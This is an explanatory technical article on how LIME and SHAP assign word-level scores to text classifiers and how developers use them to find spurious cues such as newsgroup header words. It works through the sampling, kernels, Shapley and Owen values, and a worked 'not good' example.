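# SHAP and LIME as tools for people who debug text models

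## Text classifiers, their bugs and word-level explanations

LIME and SHAP are methods for explaining a machine-learning model's output for a particular input. For a text model, each method gives every word a score that estimates how far, and in which direction, the word moved the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in 2017. Developers use both methods in debugging, where they check whether a model reaches its answers for reasons that will hold up on new text and change the model if they will not.

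### What goes in and what comes out

A text classifier assigns a piece of text a label from a fixed list, usually with a probability for each label. Spam filters are text classifiers, as are programs that sort film reviews into positive and negative. Developers build a classifier by collecting correctly labeled texts and running an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible.

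A text classifier needs its input converted to numbers. The simplest method, the bag of words, lists the words in the training texts and counts how often each occurs in a given text, ignoring their order. In *Classification of text documents using sparse features*, a worked example from the Python library scikit-learn, 2,034 training posts yield a vocabulary of 7,831 words, and a linear classifier learns one weight per word for each topic. Sorting these weights shows which words influence the model most. Most other classifiers have no such list. A neural network such as BERT, a language model that many developers adapt to classification, turns words into long vectors and mixes them according to context, so no single number inside it is the weight of a word such as "never". LIME and SHAP calculate a number of that kind for each word after the model has made its prediction.

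To judge a classifier, developers set some labelled texts aside before training and measure the test accuracy, which is the share of those texts that the finished model labels correctly. This detects a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned a quirk of the whole collection, because the texts set aside come from the same collection and have the same quirk.

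### The 20 Newsgroups classifier

The standard example uses 20 Newsgroups, a set of about 18,000 posts to 20 internet discussion groups from the early 1990s. Ribeiro and his co-authors trained a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about Atheism based on individual words. It labelled 94% of the held-out posts correctly. When they ran LIME on one of its predictions, the most influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appears in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belong to Atheism, so a model could label nearly all of them correctly without using any words about religion.

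The word comes from a line at the top of many posts, "NNTP-Posting-Host", which names the computer that sent the message. Software that splits text into words breaks this label into three. In a note on a code change, *ENH Add filters on newsgroup text*, scikit-learn's developers explain that the line appears more often in some groups than in others, and that such cues are useless for recognising topics outside these groups in 1993.

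A different type of model picked up the same cue. In O'Reilly's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, a random forest (a vote among 500 decision trees) reaches 92.4% on the same two groups, and "posting" again appears in the explanation of a correct answer. This suggests that the problem comes from the data.

Even with the headers deleted, Ribeiro and his co-authors found that the classifier relied on the names of prolific posters. In the scikit-learn example, which uses four groups, "keith" is the top word for atheism and "caltech" is fifth, because a regular contributor called Keith had a Caltech address and other people's replies quoted it. In scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, a simple classifier for the same four groups has an F-score (a measure that combines missed and false labels, with 1 as perfect) of 0.88 on the full test posts and 0.77 once headers,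 signatures and quoted passages are removed. Splitting the collection by date, as this dataset does, does little to prevent a classifier from relying on names when the same people keep posting.

The classifier's 94% accuracy on newsgroup posts overstated how well it would do on other text. Ribeiro and his co-authors gathered 819 web pages on each of the two subjects and ran the classifier on them. It got 57.3% right, where guessing would get 50%. They also trained a second version after removing by hand many of the words that would not generalise. This version scored lower on the newsgroup posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so a developer who chose between the two by test accuracy would have picked the worse one. Stray header words don't explain all of the first classifier's drop, since web pages differ from newsgroup posts in many ways and the cleaned version's accuracy also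 fell a lot. The gap of nearly 12 points between the two versions on the web pages is a fairer measure of the damage those words did.

### Bugs and spurious correlations

In ordinary programming, a bug is a mistake in the code. Machine-learning researchers use the word more loosely. In the definition that has caught on, from *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), a bug is contamination in the learning or prediction pipeline that makes a model give wrong predictions or learn associations that cause errors. The contamination can be in the training data (wrong labels, stray headers), in the model (a coding error that resets its weights) or in the inputs it receives later (texts of a kind it never trained on). Because the definition includes learning such associations, a model can have a bug even when all its test predictions are correct.

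Explanations look most useful for what Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, call "right for the wrong reasons" bugs. In contrast, they point out, a model with damaged weights gets things wrong, so the problem will show up in ordinary performance figures.

When a text classifier makes a prediction for the wrong reason, the reason is usually a spurious correlation. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) defines an attribute *a* of the text and a label *y* as a spurious pair if P(*y* | *a*) ≠ P(*y*) in the training data, meaning that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. The word "posting" meets this definition, but so would "church", which a classifier of religious posts should use. The definition therefore covers correlations that aren't spurious. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*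 (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) adds the condition that the signal correlates with the label but is not the reason for it. Whether a word is a reason depends on the task, so someone who understands the task has to judge.

A model also doesn't necessarily use every correlation in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava studied MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. To find out which such cues a model uses, they had a language model rewrite the sentences to remove the cue but keep the logical relation, then checked whether the prediction changed. Of ten cues that passed their statistical filter, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, on six. One cue with an odds ratio of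 10, far stronger than "never", had no reliable effect on either model. Counting words in the training data therefore cannot replace examining the model, which LIME and SHAP help people do.

Even a rare cue can make a model fail on the texts that contain it. Idahl and colleagues removed every negative review containing the word "movie" from a set of film reviews, so that in training the word appeared only in positive reviews. They describe such a cue by its coverage, the share of texts that contain it, and its productivity, the share of those texts that carry the label it most often appears with. ("Posting" has a coverage of 22% and a productivity of 99%.) The coverage of "movie" was below 3.3%, yet the model's accuracy on test reviews containing the word fell to 47.5%, no better than chance. If 3% of test reviews contained the word and the model got 90% of the rest right, its overall accuracy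 would drop by little more than one point, which few developers would notice.

Average accuracy can hide serious faults in a text classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT to flag toxic comments on a dataset that marks mentions of religious, racial and other groups. Average accuracy was about 93%. When they split the comments by the group mentioned and by whether the comment was toxic, accuracy was 59% in the worst of the 16 subsets.

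### What the user sees

LIME and SHAP give each word a score for how much it moved the model's output for a given text, and these scores together form an attribution. In the newsgroup example, LIME shows a bar chart of the few most influential words, with longer bars for larger scores. Next to the chart, it shows the post with those words highlighted, green for Christianity and magenta for Atheism. SHAP's documentation shows a film review with passages coloured red where they raise the model's output (here, towards "positive") and blue where they lower it.

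A word's LIME score shows roughly how much the word adds to the predicted probability. In the blog post *LIME*, a random forest gives one newsgroup post a probability of 0.57 for Atheism, and the words "Host" and "NNTP" have scores of 0.14 and 0.12. Subtracting both scores leaves 0.31. Deleting these two header words and running the forest again gives a probability close to 0.31, which changes the prediction to Christianity.

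Both methods give local explanations, each covering one prediction on one text. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general, as scikit-learn's list of top words per topic does for a linear classifier. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) classifies 46 of its 50 papers as local. Local explanations reveal little about texts that nobody inspects. If a cue occurs in 3.3% of texts, a developer who reads explanations for 20 random texts has about an even chance of never seeing it.

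LIME and SHAP are also post-hoc, which means that they require extra work after training to produce an explanation. A linear classifier doesn't need this work because its weights are both the model and the explanation. LIME and the general-purpose versions of SHAP feed the model altered copies of the text and record its outputs, without using its internals. Other post-hoc methods do use the internals, so *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) treats independence from the type of model as common among post-hoc methods but not essential. Because any post-hoc explanation is separate from the model, it may describe the model wrongly.

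### Four things to do with an explanation

A person might use the scored words to predict the model's output. In a test that researchers call forward simulation, a person sees a text and guesses the model's label. In counterfactual simulation, the person predicts what the model would do if the text were different, for example without its header. In both tests, a guess is correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong.

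To find a bug, a person looks for words that influence the prediction but shouldn't, or compares two models and picks the one without the fault. To repair a model, the person marks words it should not use or corrects labels, and a developer retrains it. The repair succeeds if the model does better on new text. Ribeiro and his co-authors had people attempt such repairs on the newsgroup classifier.

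Lastly, the person may use the model's output to help make their own decision. A moderator deciding whether to remove a comment wants to get that comment right, so success is the accuracy of the moderator's final choice.

Doing well at one of these does not imply doing well at another, and *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical reason. The paper separates the true labelling of texts, the model's labelling, and the model's errors, where the two labellings differ. An explanation derives from the model's labelling alone, so it can teach a person about the model but cannot reveal the true label or the errors unless the person knows something about the task. Most readers do know something about religion or film reviews, but how much an explanation helps still depends on the reader as well as the method.

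With the newsgroup classifier, a reader can succeed at one task and fail at another. Someone who knows no English could learn from the scores that "Posting" points to Atheism, and could predict the model's output fairly well, without suspecting a fault. A reader who spots the fault may fix only part of it, deleting the headers but leaving the posters' names in place. And a reader who overrules the model whenever "Posting" pushes it towards Atheism will be wrong about 99 times in 100 on posts like those in the training set, because the word, though a bad reason for the label, nearly always leads to the right one there.

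The tasks also call for different explanations. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, contrast a rejected loan applicant, who may want only the main factors, with a compliance officer, who must know about any use of an illegal attribute, however small. A list of the top six words might be enough for the applicant, but the officer could miss an illegal attribute that ranked seventh. Evidence about LIME and SHAP therefore has to be read task by task, since a good result in forward simulation does not show that they help with debugging.

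### Who is looking

The people who read explanations differ in what they know and what they can change. A developer trains the model and can retrain it. A domain expert, such as a doctor advising on a classifier of medical records, knows which words should matter but may know nothing about machine learning. An end user uses the model in a finished product; Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni give the example of an email program that suggests a folder, explains why and accepts corrections. A crowd worker does small paid tasks online and, in experiments, usually takes the place of one of the others.

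Users also differ in what they want from explanations. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) links AI experts with debugging, and novices with transparency and trust. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) adds people who may demand proof that a system meets legal, ethical and business standards. It warns that the formality they require can conflict with the simplicity end users want.

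Idahl and colleagues cite research on deployed systems which found that explanations are used mostly by engineers and scientists, for debugging. Experiments often involve other people. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed 15 studies of explanation-based debugging, most of them on text classifiers. Seven used selected participants, some with no background in machine learning, three used crowd workers, four used a simulation instead of people, and one did not report its set-up. Crowd workers can judge whether the word "Posting" is relevant to religion, but debugging a classifier of medical records would require doctors.

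## How LIME scores the words of a text

LIME makes thousands of altered copies of one text, records the probability that the classifier gives each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results. This model, called the surrogate, has one weight per word, and LIME shows the user the largest weights as the explanation.

### From a text to a list of scores

Suppose a classifier outputs the probability that a film review is negative, and the text is "a dull plot and dull acting". LIME lists the five distinct words and represents every copy of the text as five digits, with 1 for each word present and 0 for each word missing. The original is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The copy (1, 0, 1, 1, 1) reads "a plot and acting", because LIME deletes both occurrences of "dull" together.

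To make a copy of the text, LIME first picks how many distinct words to delete, with every number from one to all of them equally likely (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). It then deletes that many at random. On average, a copy loses about half its distinct words. For a text with 35 distinct words, one copy in 35 loses all of them, so about 140 of the usual 5,000 copies are empty.

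LIME runs the classifier on each copy, then gives more weight to copies closer to the original. It measures closeness by cosine distance, which here equals 1 − √(1 − *t*), where *t* is the share of distinct words deleted. At the default setting, a copy missing one of five words has a weight of 0.91, and a copy missing four has a weight of 0.09.

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation ξ(*x*) of a text *x* as the surrogate that minimises a sum of two terms:

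ξ(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of [ *L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*) ]

*L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

πₓ(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

Here *f* is the classifier and *g* is a surrogate from the family *G*, in this case linear models. Each copy has two forms, the text *z* and its ones and zeros *z*′. The classifier gives the label in question a probability of *f*(*z*), which the surrogate estimates as *g*(*z*′). *L* is the sum of the squared errors over all copies, each multiplied by the copy's weight πₓ(*z*). The weight depends on the distance *D* and on the kernel width σ, which controls how quickly the weight falls as copies get further from the original. (The software divides by 2σ² instead of σ², and the weights given here follow the software.) The complexity penalty Ω(*g*) is zero if the surrogate uses at most *K* words and infinite otherwise.

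Finding the best *K* words exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues select an approximate set with Lasso, a form of regression whose penalty on large weights sets many of them to exactly zero. They relax the penalty until *K* words have nonzero weights, then refit the surrogate on those words alone by weighted least squares. The coefficients of this second fit are the scores.

In the lime package, which is the software most people install, Lasso is optional rather than the default, according to the documentation. If the user asks for six words or fewer, the package adds words one at a time. For longer lists, it fits all the words and keeps those with the largest weights. The final fit is a ridge regression, which mildly penalizes large weights. Mardaoui and Garreau note that this penalty makes little difference with thousands of copies and a few dozen words.

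### What a score means

A LIME score estimates how much a word's presence raises the classifier's output, averaged over copies of the text in which many other words are missing. This can differ a lot from the effect of deleting only that word from the original text. Mardaoui and Garreau analyse a classifier that outputs 1 if a text contains "food", or contains both "about" and "everything", and 0 otherwise. In a text with all three words, deleting any one of them doesn't change the output. LIME still gives all three a positive score, because many copies are missing the other words too. For a long text and a very wide kernel, the paper's formulas give about 0.7 for "food", 0.2 each for "about" and "everything", and close to 0 for every other word.

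This averaging makes LIME better than deleting one word at a time at finding words that would still support the prediction if others were removed. Ribeiro and colleagues tested one-word deletion on decision trees and found that it often missed the words the trees used, because deleting a single word frequently left the prediction unchanged.

When the classifier is linear, the scores should match its weights, and they nearly do. Many linear text classifiers use TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in the text but rare in the collection. Mardaoui and Garreau show that a word's LIME score is then about 1.36 times the product of its classifier weight and its TF-IDF value. They derived this for a very wide kernel, but it also closely fitted 100 runs at the default width.

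Their main theorem shows that as the number of copies grows, the scores settle, with high probability, on fixed values that depend only on the classifier, the text and LIME's settings. Each run of LIME estimates these values with some random error. The theorem gives little help in choosing the number of copies, because the number that guarantees a given precision grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and with a factor that depends on the kernel width. At the default width, that factor alone is about 3 × 10⁶⁹. Far fewer copies are enough in practice. With 5,000, repeated runs on a restaurant review of 35 distinct words gave scores close to the predicted values. The analysis leaves out the step that selects *K* words, so it does not cover errors in that step.

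### What the scores leave out

A linear surrogate has no term for combinations of words, so the scores for "food", "about" and "everything" don't show the rule that produced them. A classifier that simply added 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2 for the three words would get the same explanation, even though "about" would count in that classifier without "everything".

By default, LIME represents a text with ones and zeros that mark whether each distinct word is present, which leaves out word order and repetition. If "good" appears ten times, all ten occurrences share one score. The lime package has a setting that treats each occurrence separately, which its documentation recommends only for classifiers that use word order. BERT uses word order, so a developer who explains it with the default setting is using a representation meant for models that ignore order.

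The fit of the surrogate gives some warning of these problems. The tutorial for *TextExplainer*, the version of LIME in the Python library eli5, demonstrates one failure that the fit reveals and one that it does not. The first uses an artificial classifier that labels a text "medicine" if it contains the word "medication" or has an odd number of characters. The explanation highlights "medication" and misses the rule about length, but the surrogate agrees with the classifier on only 79% of fresh copies, weighted by closeness, compared with 99% for an ordinary newsgroup classifier. The second classifier uses sequences of four or five characters instead of words, yet agreement was 92% and the highlighted words looked sensible. The tutorial notes that the fit can be good simply because the copies are too similar to expose the mistake.

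### Settings that change the list

Kernel width has the largest potential effect because it determines which copies count. The weights in this table come from the software's formula.

| Share of distinct words deleted | Width 0.1 | Width 0.25 (default) | Width 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.79 |

The package multiplies distances by 100, so users see the default width of 0.25 as 25. At that width, a copy that has lost half its words still counts half as much as a nearly complete one, which is a broad definition of "local". In one text that Mardaoui and Garreau examined, the word "came" had a negative score at a width of about 0.1 and a positive score above 0.2, so a developer would have drawn opposite conclusions about the word at the two widths. The eli5 documentation also warns that scores can depend on the width, and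 *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports the same problem on tabular data about loan applicants.

Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the kernel width. *Green LIME* (2025) explains that a classifier whose output changes in complicated ways needs a narrow kernel, but a user who already knew how the output changed would hardly need LIME. A narrow kernel can also give most samples weights near zero. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), who studied image classifiers in *GLIME*, found that the ridge penalty then dominates the fit, scores shrink towards zero and far more samples are needed.

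The random seed determines which copies LIME draws. The lime package sets no seed by default, so two runs on the same text can give different scores, and words with similar scores can change places or drop off the list. Setting a seed makes the list repeatable but no more accurate, since another seed could have produced a different list. Drawing more copies reduces the random error, but halving it takes about four times as many. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, covers one that estimates how many copies a stable explanation needs.

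The number of copies LIME needs depends on how finely it divides the text. The eli5 tutorial suggests that a few hundred may be enough when the classifier treats text as a bag of words. When eli5 deleted characters instead of words, 5,000 copies gave 56% agreement between surrogate and classifier, and 50,000 gave 86%. With 50,000 copies, explaining one text took longer than training the classifier.

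The length of the list, *K*, affects which words are selected and how they are scored. The lime package uses one selection method when asked for six words and another when asked for seven, so the longer list may not contain every word in the shorter one. The scores can also change, because the software picks the number of deletions first, which makes words tend to stay in the text together. In a long text, two given words are both present in about a third of the copies, compared with a quarter if deletions were independent. If the surrogate leaves out an influential word, some of its effect therefore shows up in the scores of the words the surrogate includes.

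LIME can replace words with a dummy word instead of deleting them, and the lime package does this when it treats each occurrence of a word separately. Deleting a word moves every later word forward, which may change the output of a classifier that checks for a particular word in third place. A dummy word keeps the positions intact, but it may itself affect the output.

### Choosing which texts to explain

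A developer with thousands of texts can read only a few explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a method called submodular pick for choosing which ones to read. It aims to show as many important words as possible without repetition.

The method first runs LIME on a large set of texts and builds a table with a row for each text and a column for each word. The entry *Wᵢⱼ* is the absolute value of word *j*'s score in text *i*. A word's overall importance is the square root of its column total, *Iⱼ* = √(Σᵢ *Wᵢⱼ*), so words that matter in many texts rank highly. The coverage of a set of texts is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of their explanations, with each word counted once.

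Suppose "posting" has an importance of 3, "host" and "church" 2 each, and "faith" and "god" 1 each. Text A's explanation contains "posting" and "host" (5 in total), B's has "posting" and "god" (4), and C's has "church" and "faith" (3). The algorithm picks A first. It picks C next because C adds 3, while B adds only 1 because A already covers "posting". Finding the best set is computationally hard, but this step-by-step choice always achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best coverage.

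Ribeiro and colleagues tested submodular pick with simulated users who had to choose the better of two classifiers of book or DVD reviews. Both classifiers had learned from artificial words that predicted the label only in the training and validation data. The simulated users chose correctly more often when submodular pick selected the texts to explain than when the texts were selected at random, especially when they saw few explanations.

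LIME's submodular pick has two drawbacks for debugging. It takes a lot of computation, because by default the lime package explains 1,000 texts to choose five, and at 5,000 copies per text the classifier runs five million times. It also favours common words. A cue that occurs in 3% of texts, like "movie" in the reviews that Idahl and colleagues altered, adds up to little importance unless its scores are large. The pick may therefore miss the texts that would expose the cue.

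### Broken text and fluent replacements

Most of the altered copies LIME makes of a text are not sentences anyone would write. In the eli5 tutorial, a copy of a post about kidney stones begins "As my kidney, isn' any can". This matters less for a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores grammar. But BERT learned from ordinary sentences, so its output on such fragments may be a poor guide to how it handles real text. The surrogate would then accurately model behaviour that never occurs in use.

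One fix is to delete larger units. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts LIME to delete whole sentences from a language model's output. This keeps each remaining sentence grammatical, but it cannot show which word in a sentence mattered. In *Improving local interpretable classifier explanations exploiting self-generated semantic features*, Angiulli, Fassetti and Nistico' (2025) vary features learned from the data and also score groups of words.

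Another fix is to have a language model write the copies, as Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues (2025) do in *LLiMe*. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object that a free paraphrase changes wording, syntax and tone at once, which makes it hard to attribute a change in the output to one word. Their method decides in advance which words must stay unchanged, and the language model fills only the gaps. The model writes 20 versions of each text, with instructions to keep the predicted label in half of them and to push the text towards a different label in the other half.

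In standard LIME, a high score for "terrible" means that the output falls when the word is missing, but in LIME-LLM it may mean that the output falls when "great" replaces it. LIME-LLM also deliberately masks words that seem important beforehand, so its altered copies of the text depend partly on which words the language model predicts will decide the label.

Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on BERT classifiers with 150 short texts: 50 sentences from film reviews, 50 hateful or offensive posts and 50 ungrammatical sentences. They used ROC-AUC to measure how well the scores agreed with the words people had marked as reasons for the label. ROC-AUC is the probability that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so random scores would get 0.5.

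| Method | Film reviews | Hateful or offensive posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| Partition SHAP (a version of SHAP) | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

People took part only as annotators, and nobody used the explanations to predict an output, find a bug or make a decision. For the film reviews and ungrammatical sentences, two annotators checked highlights that a language model had proposed, according to the paper's appendix. Agreement with human annotators also measures plausibility, not faithfulness. If a classifier relied on a word like "Posting", a faithful explanation would score badly. The test included only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, which makes agreement with people a more reasonable goal, but the classifier could still have been right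 for the wrong reasons.

If broken text merely added noise, standard LIME's scores should be near 0.5, but two of them are far below it. Reversing LIME's ranking would give 0.664 on the posts and 0.745 on the ungrammatical sentences, both better than LIME-LLM. Something systematic must be pushing the marked words down the ranking, possibly a mix-up over which label LIME's word scores refer to. The paper also gives LIME's default kernel width as 0.75, but the default for text is 25. If the text software received 0.75, a 20-word sentence missing two words would have had a weight of less than a billionth. The comparison with standard LIME is therefore weak evidence that fluent text made the difference.

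LIME-LLM's lead over Partition SHAP, which also deletes words, is smaller. On film reviews, Partition SHAP scores higher on a second measure that rewards precision (0.455 to 0.425). Fluent copies are also slow to produce. LIME-LLM took about 23 seconds per text, while Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest on a laptop in under three seconds.

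## How SHAP scores words, and why it can disagree with LIME

Like LIME, SHAP runs the classifier on copies of a text with words missing. It turns the outputs into scores using a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. In SHAP, the rule divides the difference between the classifier's output for the full text and its output with every word missing among the words.

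Suppose a sentiment classifier gives these probabilities:

| Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.5 |
| good | 0.9 |
| not | 0.4 |
| not good | 0.1 |

This classifier correctly treats "good" as praise and "not good" as criticism, but LIME and SHAP can still give the word "good" scores with opposite signs.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley calculation starts with the empty text and adds the words one at a time. If "not" comes first, the probability goes from 0.5 to 0.4, a change of −0.1. If it comes after "good", the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.1, a change of −0.8. The average, −0.45, is the Shapley value of "not". For "good", the two changes are +0.4 and −0.3, so its Shapley value is +0.05.

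For a text of any length, the Shapley value of word *i* is

φᵢ = Σ over *S* ⊆ *F*∖{*i*} of [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *F* is the set of all the words, *S* is any set of words that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the classifier's output when only the words in *S* are present. The second bracket is the change that word *i* makes when it joins *S*. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the words in *S* come before *i*. In a three-word text, it is 1/3 when *S* is empty, 1/6 for each of the other two words alone, and 1/3 when both are already there.

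The number of sets doubles with every extra word. A 20-word sentence has about a million, so software usually has to estimate the values.

### Three properties and one solution

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) considers every explanation of the form *g*(*z*′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ*z*′ᵢ, where *z*′ᵢ is 1 if word *i* is present and 0 if it is absent. LIME's surrogate has this form. The paper then requires the explanation to have three properties.

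- **Local accuracy:** the scores plus the baseline φ₀, which is the output with every word absent, add up to the classifier's output for the text. In the example, 0.5 − 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.1.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the original text gets a score of zero.
- **Consistency:** if a second model responds to the addition of word *i* at least as strongly as the first, whichever other words are present, the word's score must not be lower for the second model. In symbols, if *v*′(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*′(*S*) ≥ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) for every *S*, then φ′ᵢ ≥ φᵢ.

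Consistency matters when a developer compares a model before and after a repair. Without it, the score of "posting" could fall even though the repaired model relies on the word more.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only the Shapley values have all three properties, adapting a 1985 proof by the economist H. Peyton Young. This theorem is the main reason people give for preferring SHAP to LIME, but the solution is unique only for a given mapping from ones and zeros to actual inputs. Someone must therefore first decide what the classifier receives when a word is "absent". A different decision changes the values *v*(*S*), and therefore which scores have the three properties.

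To hide a word, standard LIME deletes it, while SHAP's text software replaces it with the model's mask token, or with "…" if the model has none. SHAP's software can also merge a run of masked words into a single mask. These choices can change the scores. Suppose the classifier in the example gives 0.8 instead of 0.5 when both words are masked, and the other three outputs stay the same. The Shapley values become −0.6 for "not" and −0.1 for "good", so "good" changes from positive to negative. Both sets of scores satisfy all three properties.

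Lundberg and Lee treated an absent word as unknown. They defined *v*(*S*) as the expected output given the words in *S*, written E[*f*(*z*) | *z*_S], which averages over what the missing words might have been. The text software instead makes one masked copy for each set of words and does no averaging, so its scores estimate different Shapley values from the ones the 2017 paper defines.

### Kernel SHAP is LIME's regression with other weights

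Lundberg and Lee also showed that a weighted linear regression gives the Shapley values. It is the regression LIME uses, with the complexity penalty Ω set to zero and the weight of each copy set to

π(*z*′) = (*M* − 1) / [ C(*M*, |*z*′|) · |*z*′| · (*M* − |*z*′|) ]

Here *M* is the number of words, |*z*′| is the number still present, and C(*M*, |*z*′|) is the number of ways to choose that many words. This formula is the Shapley kernel, and the method is Kernel SHAP. The table shows the weight of a single copy under the two kernels for a text of ten distinct words.

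| Words still present | LIME, default width | Shapley kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | infinite |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.0014 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.0003 | infinite |

The infinite weights force the surrogate to match the classifier exactly on the full text and on the empty one. Between those extremes, the Shapley kernel is symmetric, so a copy with only one word left gets the same weight as a copy with only one word missing. LIME gives the copy with one word left almost no weight.

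In the two-word example, the Shapley kernel fixes φ₀ at 0.5 and the sum of the two scores at −0.4. Based on the single-word texts alone, "not" would score −0.1 and "good" would score +0.4. Those scores add up to +0.3, which is 0.7 too high. Because both texts have the same weight, the regression subtracts 0.35 from each score, giving −0.45 for "not" and +0.05 for "good".

For longer texts, Kernel SHAP draws a sample of copies. The SHAP library draws at most 2*M* + 2,048, or 2,248 for a text of 100 words. Lundberg and Lee tested the method on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used 3 of 100, and repeated each estimate 200 times at each sample size. Kernel SHAP needed fewer runs of the model than older sampling methods to reach the same accuracy, while LIME's scores could differ a lot from the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee added a form of Lasso to the regression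 in these tests, so Kernel SHAP may use a sparsity penalty in practice even though the theorem has none.

### "Not good" in LIME

Now fit LIME's surrogate to the same four texts, counting each text once and ignoring the ridge penalty and sampling noise. At the default width, "not good" has a weight of 1, each single word 0.50 and the empty text 0.0003. The surrogate has three numbers to choose (an intercept and two scores) and in effect only three texts to match, so it matches them exactly:

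intercept + "not" + "good" = 0.1
intercept + "not" = 0.4
intercept + "good" = 0.9

The solution is −0.8 for "not", −0.3 for "good" and an intercept of 1.2. The intercept is the surrogate's estimate for the empty text. It is too high to be a probability, but the kernel gives the error on that text almost no weight.

These scores show a developer how the prediction changes when one word is removed from this text. Removing "good" raises the probability of "positive" from 0.1 to 0.4, so "good" gets −0.3. SHAP divides the total change in that probability from the empty text to the full text, −0.4, between the two words.

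A developer could misread either result. LIME's score for "good" is negative only because "not" is there, and the classifier gives "good" by itself 0.9. Without knowing this, a developer could take the score for a bug and think the classifier had learned that "good" is a word of criticism. SHAP's score is only +0.05 because "good" raises the output by 0.4 on its own and lowers it by 0.3 after "not", and the two effects nearly cancel. A developer could take that small score to mean that the word is irrelevant to the classifier.

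Both lists leave out the interaction between the words, which is how far the output for the pair falls below what their separate effects would predict. Here it is 0.1 − 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.7. SHAP adds half of this to each word's separate effect (−0.1 and +0.4). LIME, in this calculation, adds the full amount to each.

The lime package would not return exactly −0.8 and −0.3 for this text. It always deletes at least one word, so about half the copies of a two-word text would be empty, and the original would have little effect on the scores. In the more realistic case of a long text whose other words have no effect, the formulas of Mardaoui and Garreau imply that LIME gives each word about 64% of the interaction at the default width, for scores of about −0.55 and −0.05. SHAP's scores stay at −0.45 and +0.05. The two methods still give "good" opposite signs, but the difference is small enough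 that sampling noise could easily hide it. A narrower kernel moves LIME's scores towards −0.8 and −0.3.

A developer puzzled by a score can check it by running the classifier on the four texts, which takes less time than computing either explanation.

### Partition SHAP

For text, the SHAP library defaults to a different estimator, Partition SHAP. It arranges the words in a tree, with neighbouring words on the same branch, and scores each word by removing whole branches at a time. According to SHAP's documentation, the results are Owen values, which extend the Shapley value to players who belong to groups. The game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced them in 1977.

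With one level of groups, the Owen value of word *i* is

ωᵢ = Σ over *R* Σ over *T* of [ *r*! (*m* − *r* − 1)! / *m*! ] · [ *t*! (*s* − *t* − 1)! / *s*! ] · [ *v*(*Q* ∪ *T* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*Q* ∪ *T*) ]

There are *m* groups, and the word's own group has *s* words. *R* is a set of *r* other groups, *Q* contains all their words, and *T* is a set of *t* other words from the word's own group. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to such measures, describes an outer game in which each group joins as a whole or not at all, and an inner game in which the members of one group join one at a time. Each game contributes one of the two fractions.

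Partition SHAP repeats this at every fork of the tree. In a balanced tree of eight words, each word sits below three forks, and at each fork the neighbouring branch is either all there or all missing. Each word's score is therefore an average of 2³ = 8 changes, compared with 128 for the ordinary Shapley value. For a balanced tree of *n* words, each score averages about *n* changes, so the work grows with the square of the length instead of doubling with each added word.

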